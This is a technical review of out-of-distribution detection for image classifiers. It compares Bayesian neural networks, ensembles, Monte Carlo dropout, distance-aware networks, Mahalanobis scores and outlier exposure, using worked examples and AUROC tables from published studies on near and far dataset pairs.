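p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w).

Here w is a setting of the weights and D is the training data. The prior p(w) is the plausibility of the setting before training, and the likelihood p(D | w) measures how well it fits the data. Their product, once normalised, is the posterior. The argument for using it to detect OOD data has three premises:

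1. The posterior keeps every weight setting that fits the data, as long as the prior allows it.
2. These settings agree near the training data, which they all have to fit, and disagree elsewhere.
3. Disagreement is therefore a sign that an input is OOD.

Valdenegro-Toro states the standard expectation that epistemic uncertainty should be close to zero on the training set and high outside it. Even if all three premises hold, the argument for this is weaker when the OOD data resembles the training data. Two weight settings that agree on every cat in the training set may differ little on a leopard, because it shares most of a cat's features.

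### The prior decides where networks disagree

The first premise is true by definition for an exact posterior. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) dispute the second in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. They imagine a model that allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Once the data show that g is correct, no uncertainty remains, even at inputs far from the data, so even exact Bayesian inference can't detect OOD inputs in this model.

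Neural networks allow far more functions than two, so what matters is where the surviving functions differ. Away from the data, that depends on the prior. Gaussian processes make this precise. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between a function's values at x and x′. After training on inputs x₁ to xₙ, the variance at a new input x* is

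σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σ βᵢ(x*) k(x*, xᵢ),

where the coefficients βᵢ depend on the training inputs and on x*. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the sum is the reduction due to the data.

With the popular RBF kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²), the first term is 1 everywhere and the sum is large only near training inputs. Suppose there is one training input and the noise variance is 0.01. The variance then rises from 0.01 at that input to 0.64 at a distance of l and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3l, as the argument for BNNs requires.

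A prior with the kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ allows only straight lines through the origin. After one observation at x = 1, with the same noise, the variance is about 0.0099x*². At x* = 0.1 the variance is a hundred times smaller than at the training input, although there are no data at 0.1. The inference is exact in both cases, and only the prior differs.

A BNN with a suitable prior over its weights becomes a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide, which makes exact inference possible for regression. The kernel depends on the activation function. D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernel for ReLU, a very common choice, lacks both of the RBF kernel's useful properties, constant prior variance and covariance that tracks distance. When the training data formed two concentric rings, ReLU networks did not show high uncertainty in the centre or in the gap between the rings. Cosine activations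 give a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and the uncertainty of networks with these activations followed the data on a simpler two-cluster dataset.

These are two-dimensional toy problems, but the results don't depend on infinite width. Networks of moderate width behaved similarly under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a computationally intensive method that samples from the posterior with few approximations. For one architecture, two different priors over the weights both fitted the data well but gave very different uncertainty estimates away from the data.

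Choosing a prior that generalises well can make OOD detection worse. On data with a repeating pattern, a periodic kernel had about half the test error of the RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029), but it also stayed confident far outside the training range, because a periodic kernel implies that the pattern continues. Something similar may happen with near-OOD images. A network that generalises well to unusual cats has to be confident about some images unlike those it was trained on, and these may include leopards.

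The third premise holds less well when the training set is large. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the posterior narrows as training data are added. With unlimited data it would shrink to a point and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but OOD inputs would still exist. To show this, they fitted a Bayesian last layer to a pretrained network's features for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

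The demonstration uses a single linear layer, where the narrowing is especially likely because enough data can determine all the weights. D'Angelo and Henning note that, in general, disagreement may persist outside the range of the training data because no amount of data within that range determines the function outside it. Still, if Li, Lu and colleagues are right about typical networks, BNNs should have their largest advantage on small training sets.

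### Exact and near-exact inference on images

D'Angelo and Henning also applied exact inference to MNIST. They trained each model on 1,000 images of two digits, such as 0 and 1, and treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1. The other eight digits served as similar OOD data and FashionMNIST as dissimilar data. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over five pairs of digits.

| Prior | Other digits | FashionMNIST |
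|---|---|---|
| RBF kernel, l = 1 | 84.9 | 89.3 |
| RBF kernel, l = 5 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| RBF kernel, l = 10 | 88.4 | 99.0 |
| Infinitely wide ReLU network | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| Infinitely wide cosine network, large weight variance | 89.5 | 97.3 |

Exact inference separates clothing from digits almost perfectly under most of these priors, but no prior reaches 90% on unseen digits. The differences between priors in the middle column are small compared with the variation between digit pairs, which has a standard deviation of about 6 points.

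The ReLU network does as well as the RBF kernel, even though the RBF kernel has the better theoretical justification. The RBF kernel measures distance pixel by pixel, and by this measure some OOD images are closer to the training images than some test digits are. A small length scale l therefore makes the model uncertain about valid digits, while a large l makes it confident about some OOD images.

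*Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports a more favourable result for infinitely wide networks, but for calibration. A pretrained network with an infinitely wide last layer was better calibrated than one with a finite last layer. However, a well-calibrated model can still fail to separate two datasets.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to an exact posterior for a realistic image network. It ran HMC on a 20-layer ResNet with 40,960 CIFAR-10 training images and drew 720 samples, which took computation equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data. It scored images by the highest class probability after averaging over the samples.

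| OOD dataset, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset | HMC | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 85.7 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| SVHN | 88.1 | 96.7 | 99.1 |

HMC matches ODIN on the near pair but trails it by more than 8 points of AUROC on the far pair. Switching from CIFAR-100 to SVHN adds only 2.4 points for HMC, compared with 11 for each of the other two methods. The comparison omits MSP on a single ordinary network, so it doesn't show how much the posterior itself contributes. However, HMC's results make it hard to attribute the modest results of other BNNs entirely to poor approximations.

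### BNNs with small training sets

Raina and Schmah tested BNNs with at most 5,000 training images, where, in theory, they should have the best chance. They compared Bayesian and ordinary versions of the same scores. The Bayesian version of softmax entropy, for example, is predictive entropy. For scores based on logits, such as the maximum logit, they averaged the logits over the sampled networks and then computed the score from the average.

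For MNIST they trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, from scratch. For CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The ordinary version started from the pretrained weights, and the Bayesian version used them to set its prior. The results below are AUROCs in percent for models trained on 5,000 images. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and notMNIST contains letters in various fonts.

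| Dataset pair | Softmax entropy (ordinary) | Predictive entropy (Bayesian) | Mutual information (Bayesian) | Maximum logit (ordinary / Bayesian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST vs FashionMNIST | 79.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 83.4 / 98.2 |
| MNIST vs Omniglot | 71.7 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 59.2 / 100.0 |
| MNIST vs KMNIST | 84.0 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 82.9 / 94.5 |
| MNIST vs notMNIST | 82.5 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 79.0 / 92.9 |
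| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 78.4 | 82.8 / 84.8 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 90.8 | 91.1 | 79.0 | 91.4 / 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Places365 | 92.5 | 93.4 | 60.8 | 93.3 / 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Textures | 95.9 | 96.9 | 56.4 | 95.3 / 97.6 |

The Bayesian version of entropy gains 15 points on MNIST vs FashionMNIST but less than one on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. On the CIFAR pair, it would still have to reject 54% of CIFAR-10 images to detect 95% of CIFAR-100 images.

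In the other CIFAR-10 rows, the gain from predictive entropy is small even on dissimilar data, at 0.3 points on SVHN and 1.1 on Textures. These rows therefore don't support the conclusion that BNNs help only with dissimilar data. The large gains come from the MNIST experiments and the small ones from the CIFAR-10 experiments, and the two sets of experiments differ in network, pretraining and prior as well as in the images.

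The MNIST results fit the prediction that BNNs help most when data are scarce. Averaged over the four OOD datasets, predictive entropy beats softmax entropy by 39 points with 500 training images, 19 with 1,000 and 16 with 5,000.

### Far pairs are not always easy

Mutual information reverses the expected order on CIFAR-10, reaching 78.4% on CIFAR-100 but only 56.4% on Textures. The maximum logit of the ordinary network trained on 500 MNIST images has an AUROC of only 5.6% on Omniglot, so it is nearly always larger for an Omniglot character than for a digit.

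An AUROC this far below chance means the score separates the datasets well but ranks them in the wrong order. Other scores also separate them well. Distance to the nearest training examples, computed from the same network's logits, reaches 99.1%, and the Bayesian version of the maximum logit reaches 99.9%. Logits have no upper limit, so an unfamiliar input that strongly activates the network can get a large one. Reversing the ordinary score would fix this case, but knowing to reverse it would require examples of the OOD data.

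Far pairs can therefore be easy for one score and very hard for another. On Textures, a far dataset, the nine scores in the study range from 56% to 98%. On CIFAR-100, which is more similar to the training data, they range only from 78% to 85%. Similar data seem to limit how well any of the scores can do.

These results also seem unstable. Softmax entropy on Omniglot rises from 14.5% with 500 training images to 85.8% with 1,000, then falls to 71.7% with 5,000. More data shouldn't make detection worse by 14 points, so chance differences between training runs probably explain part of the variation.

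### What else differed between the networks

The BNNs were also more accurate classifiers. With 500 MNIST images, the BNN's accuracy was 92.6% and the ordinary network's was 84.2%. Lower accuracy can reduce AUROC, as the swap of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 suggested. But with 5,000 images the accuracies were 97.9% and 97.0%, and the BNN's AUROC with predictive entropy was still 16 points higher on average. The difference in accuracy therefore can't explain most of the MNIST gain. On CIFAR-10 the BNN's accuracy was 1.8 points higher, which could easily account for a gain of less than one point on CIFAR-100.

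A more serious problem is that the prior also acts as a regulariser, limiting overfitting by discouraging extreme weights. Raina and Schmah describe the training of the ordinary LeNet-5 as approximate maximum likelihood, which has no prior. The MNIST gain could therefore come from averaging over many networks or from better regularisation. Testing a single network trained with the same prior would help to separate the two explanations.

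The posteriors were also far from exact. Raina and Schmah used a mean-field approximation, which gives each weight its own independent normal distribution. In the MNIST experiments, they also multiplied the term that keeps the posterior close to the prior by 0.1. The results therefore apply to a practical approximation and don't show how well the true posterior would perform.

Pretraining also complicates the CIFAR-10 results. ImageNet contains many kinds of animals, vehicles and household objects, so the pretrained weights already reflect classes much like those in CIFAR-100. Both versions had this advantage, so the comparison is fair. But neither network was learning from only 5,000 images, and there may have been little left for a Bayesian method to add.

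### Why mutual information often loses to predictive entropy

Mutual information detected OOD data less well than predictive entropy on every CIFAR-10 pair, with a gap of 40 points on Textures. According to the argument for BNNs, mutual information should do better, because it leaves out the average entropy of the individual networks, which predictive entropy includes.

One reason is that the average entropy is often useful for detection. Suppose every sampled network gives an OOD image the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The predictive entropy is high, at 1.03, but the mutual information is zero because the networks agree. For an ID image, suppose half the networks give (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and half give (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The predictive entropy is only 0.27, but the mutual information is 0.015. Mutual information therefore wrongly ranks the ID image as more uncertain than the OOD image, while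 predictive entropy ranks them correctly.

Most images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are clear, so an ambiguous prediction is a sign of OOD data. If the training set contained many ambiguous images, predictive entropy would flag many valid inputs as OOD. Half of DirtyMNIST, for example, consists of digits that could be read in more than one way.

The Textures result suggests that the sampled networks often agreed on uncertain answers in this way. Catching 95% of Textures images with mutual information means rejecting 55% of CIFAR-10 images. Given the AUROC of 56.4%, a random Textures image must score higher than a random image from that 55% less than a quarter of the time. The networks evidently disagreed more about many ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs than about textures.

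Raina and Schmah attribute the weaker results of mutual information on CIFAR-10 to the simple normal prior, since mutual information did nearly as well as predictive entropy on MNIST, where they used a more flexible mixture of two normals. In an earlier paper, *Logit Disagreement* (2025), Raina trained a larger ResNet on the full CIFAR-10 training set, again with a normal prior based on ImageNet weights. At test time, Raina multiplied the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100 to make samples vary more. Mutual information then reached 93.9% on Textures, one point below predictive entropy. The extra data and larger network may have helped, but the result suggests that the main problem was a posterior too narrow for samples to disagree meaningfully, rather than the form of the prior.

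Other studies give a mixed picture:

- *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found mutual information the most reliable of three measures of epistemic uncertainty with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, and warned that this may depend on the kind of shift.
- In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), mutual information was within 0.3 points of the standard deviation of the predictions for four types of BNN, but all of them had AUROCs of only 61% to 64%.
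- *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports that the best detection scores often don't measure disagreement. Its OOD data are corrupted ImageNet images, so the result concerns covariate shift and not new classes.

### Measuring disagreement in the logits

Raina's proposal is to measure disagreement before the softmax. Each of M sampled networks gives a logit z_m for the class that the BNN as a whole predicts. After replacing any negative logits with a tiny positive number, Raina divides each logit by their sum to get a share η_m, and computes

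D = 1/Σ η_m².

D equals M when all the logits are equal and is close to 1 when one network accounts for nearly the whole sum. A low D therefore means strong disagreement among the networks and suggests an OOD input.

Suppose four networks have logits of 16, 12, 8 and 4 for the predicted class, and logits of 0 for two other classes. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and D is 3.33 instead of 4. The softmax removes most of this disagreement because it turns the same logits into probabilities between 0.96 and 1, so the mutual information is only about 0.01.

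D depends on the size of the logits as well as their disagreement. For positive logits, it equals M/(1 + s²/z̄²), where z̄ is their mean and s their standard deviation. D therefore falls when the logits spread out around the same mean, or when their mean drops and the spread stays the same. Part of its success may come from the size of the logits, which the maximum-logit score already uses.

The next table compares the three scores on Raina's BNNs. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR@95 (here the share of OOD images missed), both in percent.

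| Dataset pair | Mutual information | Predictive entropy | Logit disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST vs FashionMNIST | 95.8 / 28.6 | 98.8 / 6.0 | 98.1 / 8.7 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 89.8 / 53.5 | 90.3 / 50.7 | 89.8 / 44.4 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 94.8 / 33.6 | 96.7 / 21.6 | 96.8 / 16.1 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Textures | 93.9 / 43.8 | 94.9 / 37.1 | 95.0 / 34.0 |

Logit disagreement has a higher AUROC than mutual information on every dataset pair except CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where the two are equal. On that pair, it still lowers the share of missed CIFAR-100 images by 9 percentage points. A user with a fixed threshold would benefit on similar data, even though the ranking of ID and OOD images is no better.

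### Full training sets and other approximations

The evidence from full-sized training sets depends heavily on how researchers approximate the posterior. *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee, 2020) compares an ordinary wide ResNet with two posterior approximations that take little compute. Monte Carlo dropout averages several predictions made with dropout switched on. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the network's weights from late in training and samples from it. All three methods use entropy as the OOD score.

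| Dataset pair | Ordinary | Dropout | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 86.3 | 89.9 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 89.7 | 96.3 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 81.5 | 85.6 | 94.2 |

SWAG gains 6 to 7 points on the near pairs and 9 to 13 on the far ones. In a workshop paper that year, *A Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection*, the same researchers (MacNamee, Pakrashi and Mitros, 2020) wrote more cautiously that Bayesian models "on certain occasions marginally outperform" ordinary ones, while the longer paper concludes that they "indeed outperform" them. SWAG's results support the stronger wording, but dropout's are less consistent. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, dropout did slightly worse than the ordinary network on LSUN bedrooms. Both papers found that AUROC falls when the ID and OOD classes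 overlap even slightly.

A larger and more recent benchmark is less favourable to Bayesian neural networks. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested 23 uncertainty methods in *probly* and based their ImageNet test on OpenOOD's near and far groups. The table gives near and far AUROC for an ordinary network and three Bayesian approximations.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
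|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2 / 91.2 | 77.7 / 77.9 |
| BNN | 82.8 / 83.5 | 74.8 / 77.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.8 / 89.4 | 77.3 / 78.0 |
| Laplace approximation | 86.8 / 90.1 | 78.5 / 82.1 |

The BNN is 3 to 4 points worse than the ordinary network on near-OOD data. The choice of score may be part of the reason. Hofman and colleagues used each method's own measure of epistemic uncertainty, which for a BNN is usually mutual information. Entropy might have made the BNN look better, as it did in Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 experiments.

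The Laplace approximation, which did best of the three, starts from a trained network and places a normal distribution around its weights. The distribution's precision (the inverse of its variance) is the sum of the Hessian, which measures how quickly the fit to the training data worsens as the weights change, and the prior precision λ, which is the same for every weight. Where the data determine a combination of weights precisely, the Hessian is large, so that combination hardly varies between sampled networks.

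According to the argument for BNNs, the Hessian should be the useful part, because it contains the information about what the data have determined. Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2024), in *Unveiling Empirical Pathologies of Laplace Approximation for Uncertainty Estimation*, removed it. They applied the approximation to the last layer only and tuned nothing but λ. Every weight then has variance 1/λ, so for an image with feature vector v, every logit has variance

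‖v‖²/λ.

The variance depends only on the length of the feature vector, so it contains no information about where the training data lie beyond what the features already reflect. The table compares this version with MSP and a common version that includes an approximate Hessian (K-FAC).

| ID dataset | MSP, near / far | Laplace with Hessian, near / far | Prior precision only, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
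| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 90.0 / 92.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 81.5 / 80.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 81.7 / 88.9 | 81.9 / 89.5 |

On both CIFAR datasets, the K-FAC version gives almost exactly the same AUROC as MSP, so its posterior seems too narrow to change the ranking of the images. Without the Hessian, AUROC rises by 1 to 2 points on the near groups. A likely explanation is that the mean and the standard deviation of a logit now both grow with the length of the feature vector, so a long vector no longer guarantees a confident prediction. Disagreement caused by gaps in the training data can't explain the gain, since the simplified posterior doesn't represent those gaps. The gain doesn't carry over to ImageNet-200, where MSP beats all the Laplace versions on the near group.

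## How do Bayesian methods compare with ensembles and single-network methods?

A BNN makes many predictions for every image, so an ordinary network that makes only one is a weak baseline. With the same amount of computation, a developer could train several ordinary networks and average their predictions. Methods that need less computation keep a single network and either measure distances between its features or change its training data. OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, covers many of these single-network methods, but its main results include neither deep ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout, so direct comparisons have to come from smaller studies.

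### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

The networks in a deep ensemble, often five, share one architecture. Their training differs only in the random starting weights and the order of the training images, which is enough for them to learn different weights and make different mistakes. The score is usually the MSP or entropy of their averaged prediction. With five networks, training and prediction both take five times as much computation as with one.

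Monte Carlo dropout produces varied predictions from a single network by switching off random units at test time. Ordinary dropout does this only during training, to limit overfitting. The score is computed from the average of perhaps 50 passes. The method is considered approximately Bayesian because, under certain assumptions, each random selection of units acts as a sample from an approximate posterior. Training takes no more computation than usual, but all the samples share one set of weights, so they stay close to a single solution, whereas the members of an ensemble can reach quite different ones.

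Both methods also allow a score based purely on disagreement among the predictions. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) found that the variance of the predictions worked less well than the MSP or entropy of the average prediction. This agrees with the weak results of mutual information for BNNs on CIFAR-10.

### Distance-aware networks

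A softmax always divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes, even for an image that is far from all of them. Distance-aware networks avoid this by scoring how close an image's feature vector is to those of the training data, and they need only one pass per image.

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) learns a centre e_c for each class c and computes

K_c = exp(−‖W_c v − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

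where W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of dimensions of e_c, and σ sets how quickly the closeness falls off. K_c is 1 at the centre of the class and approaches 0 far away. The uncertainty is one minus the largest K_c, so an image far from every centre gets a high score.

SNGP (spectral-normalised Gaussian process) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance σ² grows with distance from the training features. A common approximation then divides each logit by √(1 + πσ²/8) before the softmax. If the logits are 4, 1 and 0, the largest probability is 0.94 with zero variance and 0.70 with a variance of 10.

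DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) leaves the classifier's last layer alone and fits a normal distribution to the training features of each class. Its score is the density

q(v) = Σ π_c N(v; μ_c, Σ_c),

where π_c is the share of training images in class c, and μ_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of their features. A low density suggests an OOD input.

All three scores fail if the network maps a new kind of image onto the features of a known class. An ordinary classifier may well do this, since it only has to keep the known classes apart. SNGP and DDU counter it with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. In a ResNet, a block turns its input x into h(x) = x + g(x). If g stretches distances by a factor of at most α < 1, then

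(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖,

so two different inputs can't collapse onto each other. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, however. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the network may still shrink a distance to a thousandth of its size or stretch it 58-fold. It also concerns distances between pixels, and a leopard may be no further from the training cats in pixels than the cats are from one another. Distance awareness in this sense promises more for far-OOD images than for near-OOD ones.

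### Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score (MDS in OpenOOD) is a simpler relative of DDU that works on any trained classifier. It measures the distance to each class mean in units of the features' own spread,

d_c(v) = (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_c),

with one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, and takes the smallest d_c as the uncertainty. The relative version (RMDS) fits one more normal distribution to all the training features regardless of class, calculates the distance d_0 to that, and uses

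min d_c(v) − d_0(v).

An idealised example shows why the subtraction matters when OOD data resemble the training data. Suppose two classes have 100 features and differ only in the first, whose mean is 3 in one class and −3 in the other. Within each class, every feature varies independently with variance 1. An OOD image lies at 0 in the first feature, halfway between the classes, and looks like the training data in the other 99. Its Mahalanobis distance averages 9 + 99 = 108, against 1 + 99 = 100 for an ID image. But the other 99 features give both distances a standard deviation of about 14, so the AUROC is only about 66%. Subtracting the background distance d_0, which contains the same 99 terms, cancels them. The OOD image then scores 9, which almost no ID image exceeds, and the AUROC is over 99%.

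The subtraction also removes useful evidence when an OOD image looks unusual in one of the 99 other features, as a texture or a house number might. One would therefore expect the relative version to help most on near-OOD data, and the results from Zhang and colleagues fit that (AUROC in percent):

| ID dataset | Mahalanobis, near / far | Relative Mahalanobis, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2 / 89.7 | 89.8 / 92.2 |
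| CIFAR-100 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 80.2 / 82.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 82.6 / 88.1 |
| ImageNet-1k | 55.4 / 74.3 | 77.0 / 86.4 |

The gain is larger on the near group in every row, but it mostly makes up for a low starting score. On the near groups, relative Mahalanobis beats MSP by 1 to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k and is slightly behind MSP on the other two datasets.

Kim and colleagues found an extreme case of the plain version's weakness. Earlier work had reported an AUROC of 98.2% for Mahalanobis on CIFAR-100 vs LSUN, using resized LSUN images with visible artefacts. When they resized the original images properly and trained on 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes, they got 51.8%, and they left the method out of their comparison. The smaller set of classes may explain part of the drop, but a fall to near chance suggests that the detector was mainly detecting the artefacts.

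### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. Alongside the ID images, the network trains on a large set of unrelated images, the outliers, and learns to spread its probability evenly over the C known classes when it receives one. The loss is

average of −log p(y | x) over ID images + λ × average of −(1/C) Σ log p(c | x̃) over outliers,

where y is the correct class of x, x̃ is an outlier and λ is usually 0.5. The second term is smallest when every class has probability 1/C. After training, MSP serves as the score as usual. The method costs little at test time, but it gives the network information that no BNN or ensemble in these comparisons has, so a win for it doesn't show that the others estimate uncertainty badly from the same data.

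### Results on similar and dissimilar pairs

Two studies compare several of these methods on the same networks and include held-out classes of the ID dataset as OOD data. Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two randomly chosen classes from each of the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, such as flowers and large carnivores. They held out the other three classes in each superclass, so every OOD class has similar classes in the training data. For their second benchmark, they trained a ResNet-152 on 200 ImageNet classes and chose 200 OOD classes that each share a parent category with a training class.

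*UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) splits CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in half by class number and trains a small ResNet on the first half. Its Bayesian neural network uses Bayes by Backprop, a mean-field approximation like the one in Raina and Schmah's experiments. Both studies use five-member ensembles.

The table gives the AUROC in percent. The rows with 40 CIFAR-100 classes or 200 ImageNet classes come from Kim and colleagues, and the others from Oberdiek and colleagues. Only numbers within a row are comparable, and a dash means the study didn't test that method.

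| ID classes | OOD data | Ordinary network (MSP) | Dropout | BNN | Ensemble | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of CIFAR-100 | other 60 classes (near) | 72.2 | 72.4 | – | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| 40 of CIFAR-100 | SVHN (far) | 74.9 | 79.2 | – | 81.4 | 96.1 |
| 40 of CIFAR-100 | Textures (far) | 70.7 | 68.8 | – | 77.5 | 97.7 |
| 200 of ImageNet | 200 related classes (near) | 77.5 | 77.7 | – | 79.1 | 79.2 |
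| 200 of ImageNet | Caltech-256 objects (far) | 83.1 | 83.9 | – | 87.0 | 84.9 |
| 5 of CIFAR-10 | other 5 classes (near) | 64.5 | 63.5 | 66.8 | 66.9 | – |
| 5 of CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 71.0 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 72.0 | – |
| 50 of CIFAR-100 | other 50 classes (near) | 62.4 | 63.0 | 64.2 | 67.0 | – |
| 50 of CIFAR-100 | SVHN (far) | 66.3 | 65.7 | 72.6 | 75.0 | – |
| 100 of Tiny ImageNet | other 100 classes (near) | 58.2 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 60.7 | – |
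| 100 of Tiny ImageNet | SVHN (far) | 63.3 | 63.5 | 74.2 | 73.5 | – |

Ensembles beat the ordinary network on all five near pairs, but only by 2 to 5 points. The BNN matches the ensemble on the CIFAR-10 classes and is nearly 3 points behind it on the other two near pairs. The BNN gains about 2 points over the ordinary network on two of these three pairs and nothing on the third, compared with 5 to 11 points on SVHN. The networks and training images are the same for both kinds of OOD data, so this is more direct evidence than Raina and Schmah's contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10 that a BNN helps less when the OOD data is similar to the training data.

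The gains on far-OOD datasets are inconsistent, though. With MNIST as the OOD dataset, the BNN does 7 points worse than the ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 classes and 4 points worse than the one trained on CIFAR-100 classes. On FashionMNIST, the ensemble does 1 to 2 points worse than MSP with all three ID datasets.

Dropout barely changes the near-OOD results except on Tiny ImageNet, where it gains 3 points. Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee found gains of 2 to 4 points for dropout on CIFAR near pairs, while Hofman and colleagues found a loss of about 3 points on CIFAR-10. These results are too inconsistent to call dropout a reliable improvement for near-OOD detection.

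None of the near results would be good enough for most uses. Oberdiek and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 88% for the ensemble on the 50 held-out CIFAR-100 classes, so a threshold that limits one kind of error to 5% gives an 88% rate of the other. The results are poor partly because low accuracy tends to lower AUROC, and the ordinary network classifies only 56% of the CIFAR-100 images and 36% of the Tiny ImageNet images correctly. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 82%, but the training half of that split contains cats, deer and automobiles, while the held-out half contains the similar classes of dogs, horses and trucks.

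### When outlier exposure fails

Outlier exposure shows the sharpest contrast between near and far pairs. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark from Kim and colleagues, it scores 21 points higher than MSP on SVHN and 27 higher on Textures, but a point lower on the held-out classes. Its classification accuracy also drops, from 74.4% to 72.9%.

The source of the outliers probably explains much of this. They came from Tiny ImageNet, after Kim and colleagues had removed 42 classes that overlap with CIFAR-100. The network can therefore recognise outliers by how Tiny ImageNet images differ from CIFAR images, which also helps it detect house numbers and textures, since these don't come from CIFAR either. The 60 held-out classes do come from CIFAR, and the network never had to tell one CIFAR class from another to spot an outlier in training. In the ImageNet benchmark, the outliers were 394 further classes from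 ImageNet, the same collection as the ID data, so the network couldn't rely on differences between collections. There, outlier exposure gained about 2 points on the related classes and also improved accuracy.

The high average of outlier exposure on OpenOOD's near group for CIFAR-100 (88.3%) doesn't contradict this, since half of that group is Tiny ImageNet, which resembles the outliers. If the detector were perfect on Tiny ImageNet, it would score 76.6% on CIFAR-10, below MSP's 78.5%, so the average is compatible with no improvement on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. But with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the average of 94.8% implies at least 89.6% on CIFAR-100, which is 2 points better than MSP.

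Oberdiek and colleagues tested the best case for training with outliers by using images from the OOD datasets themselves to train reference models. One model was trained to give these images maximum entropy, much as in outlier exposure. With 50 CIFAR-100 classes as ID data, its AUROC was 99.8% on MNIST, 97.5% on FashionMNIST and 87.0% on SVHN, but only 64.4% on the other 50 classes. The plain ensemble, trained without OOD images, reached 67.0% on those classes. The held-out classes may have made up only a small part of the reference model's outliers, and the network was small. Still, the result suggests that poor near-OOD detection is not simply due to a lack of OOD training data.

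Oberdiek and colleagues' method trains on generated outliers instead of real ones. A generative adversarial network produces images just outside each class, and the classifier learns to reject them as members of that class. With dropout, the method reached 71.3% on the CIFAR-10 near pair, 4 points more than the ensemble, but only matched it on the CIFAR-100 near pair.

### Does disagreement between networks add anything?

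The usual explanation for the success of ensembles is the same as for BNNs: the networks agree where they have training data and disagree elsewhere. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested it directly. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p by

U(p) = 1 − Σ p(c)²,

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. For an ensemble with average prediction p̄, this splits exactly into two parts:

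U(p̄) = diversity + average U of the members,

where the diversity is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes. If two networks output (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), each has an uncertainty of 0.185, the average prediction has 0.546, and the remaining 0.361 is diversity.

Diversity was higher on OOD images. But single networks are also less sure about these images, and diversity tends to rise with the members' uncertainty. Abe and colleagues therefore compared only ID and OOD images on which the members were equally uncertain on average. If diversity helped identify unfamiliar images beyond what the members' uncertainty already shows, it should still be higher on the OOD images. They found almost no difference, at most a few percentage points, across ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet ones.

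A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that diversity is 0.02 for every image with low average uncertainty and 0.15 for every image with high average uncertainty, whether ID or OOD. If 20% of ID images and 60% of OOD images fall in the high group, the mean diversity is 0.046 on ID data and 0.098 on OOD data. Mean diversity is then about twice as high on OOD data, but once an image's average uncertainty is known, its diversity gives no further information about whether it is OOD.

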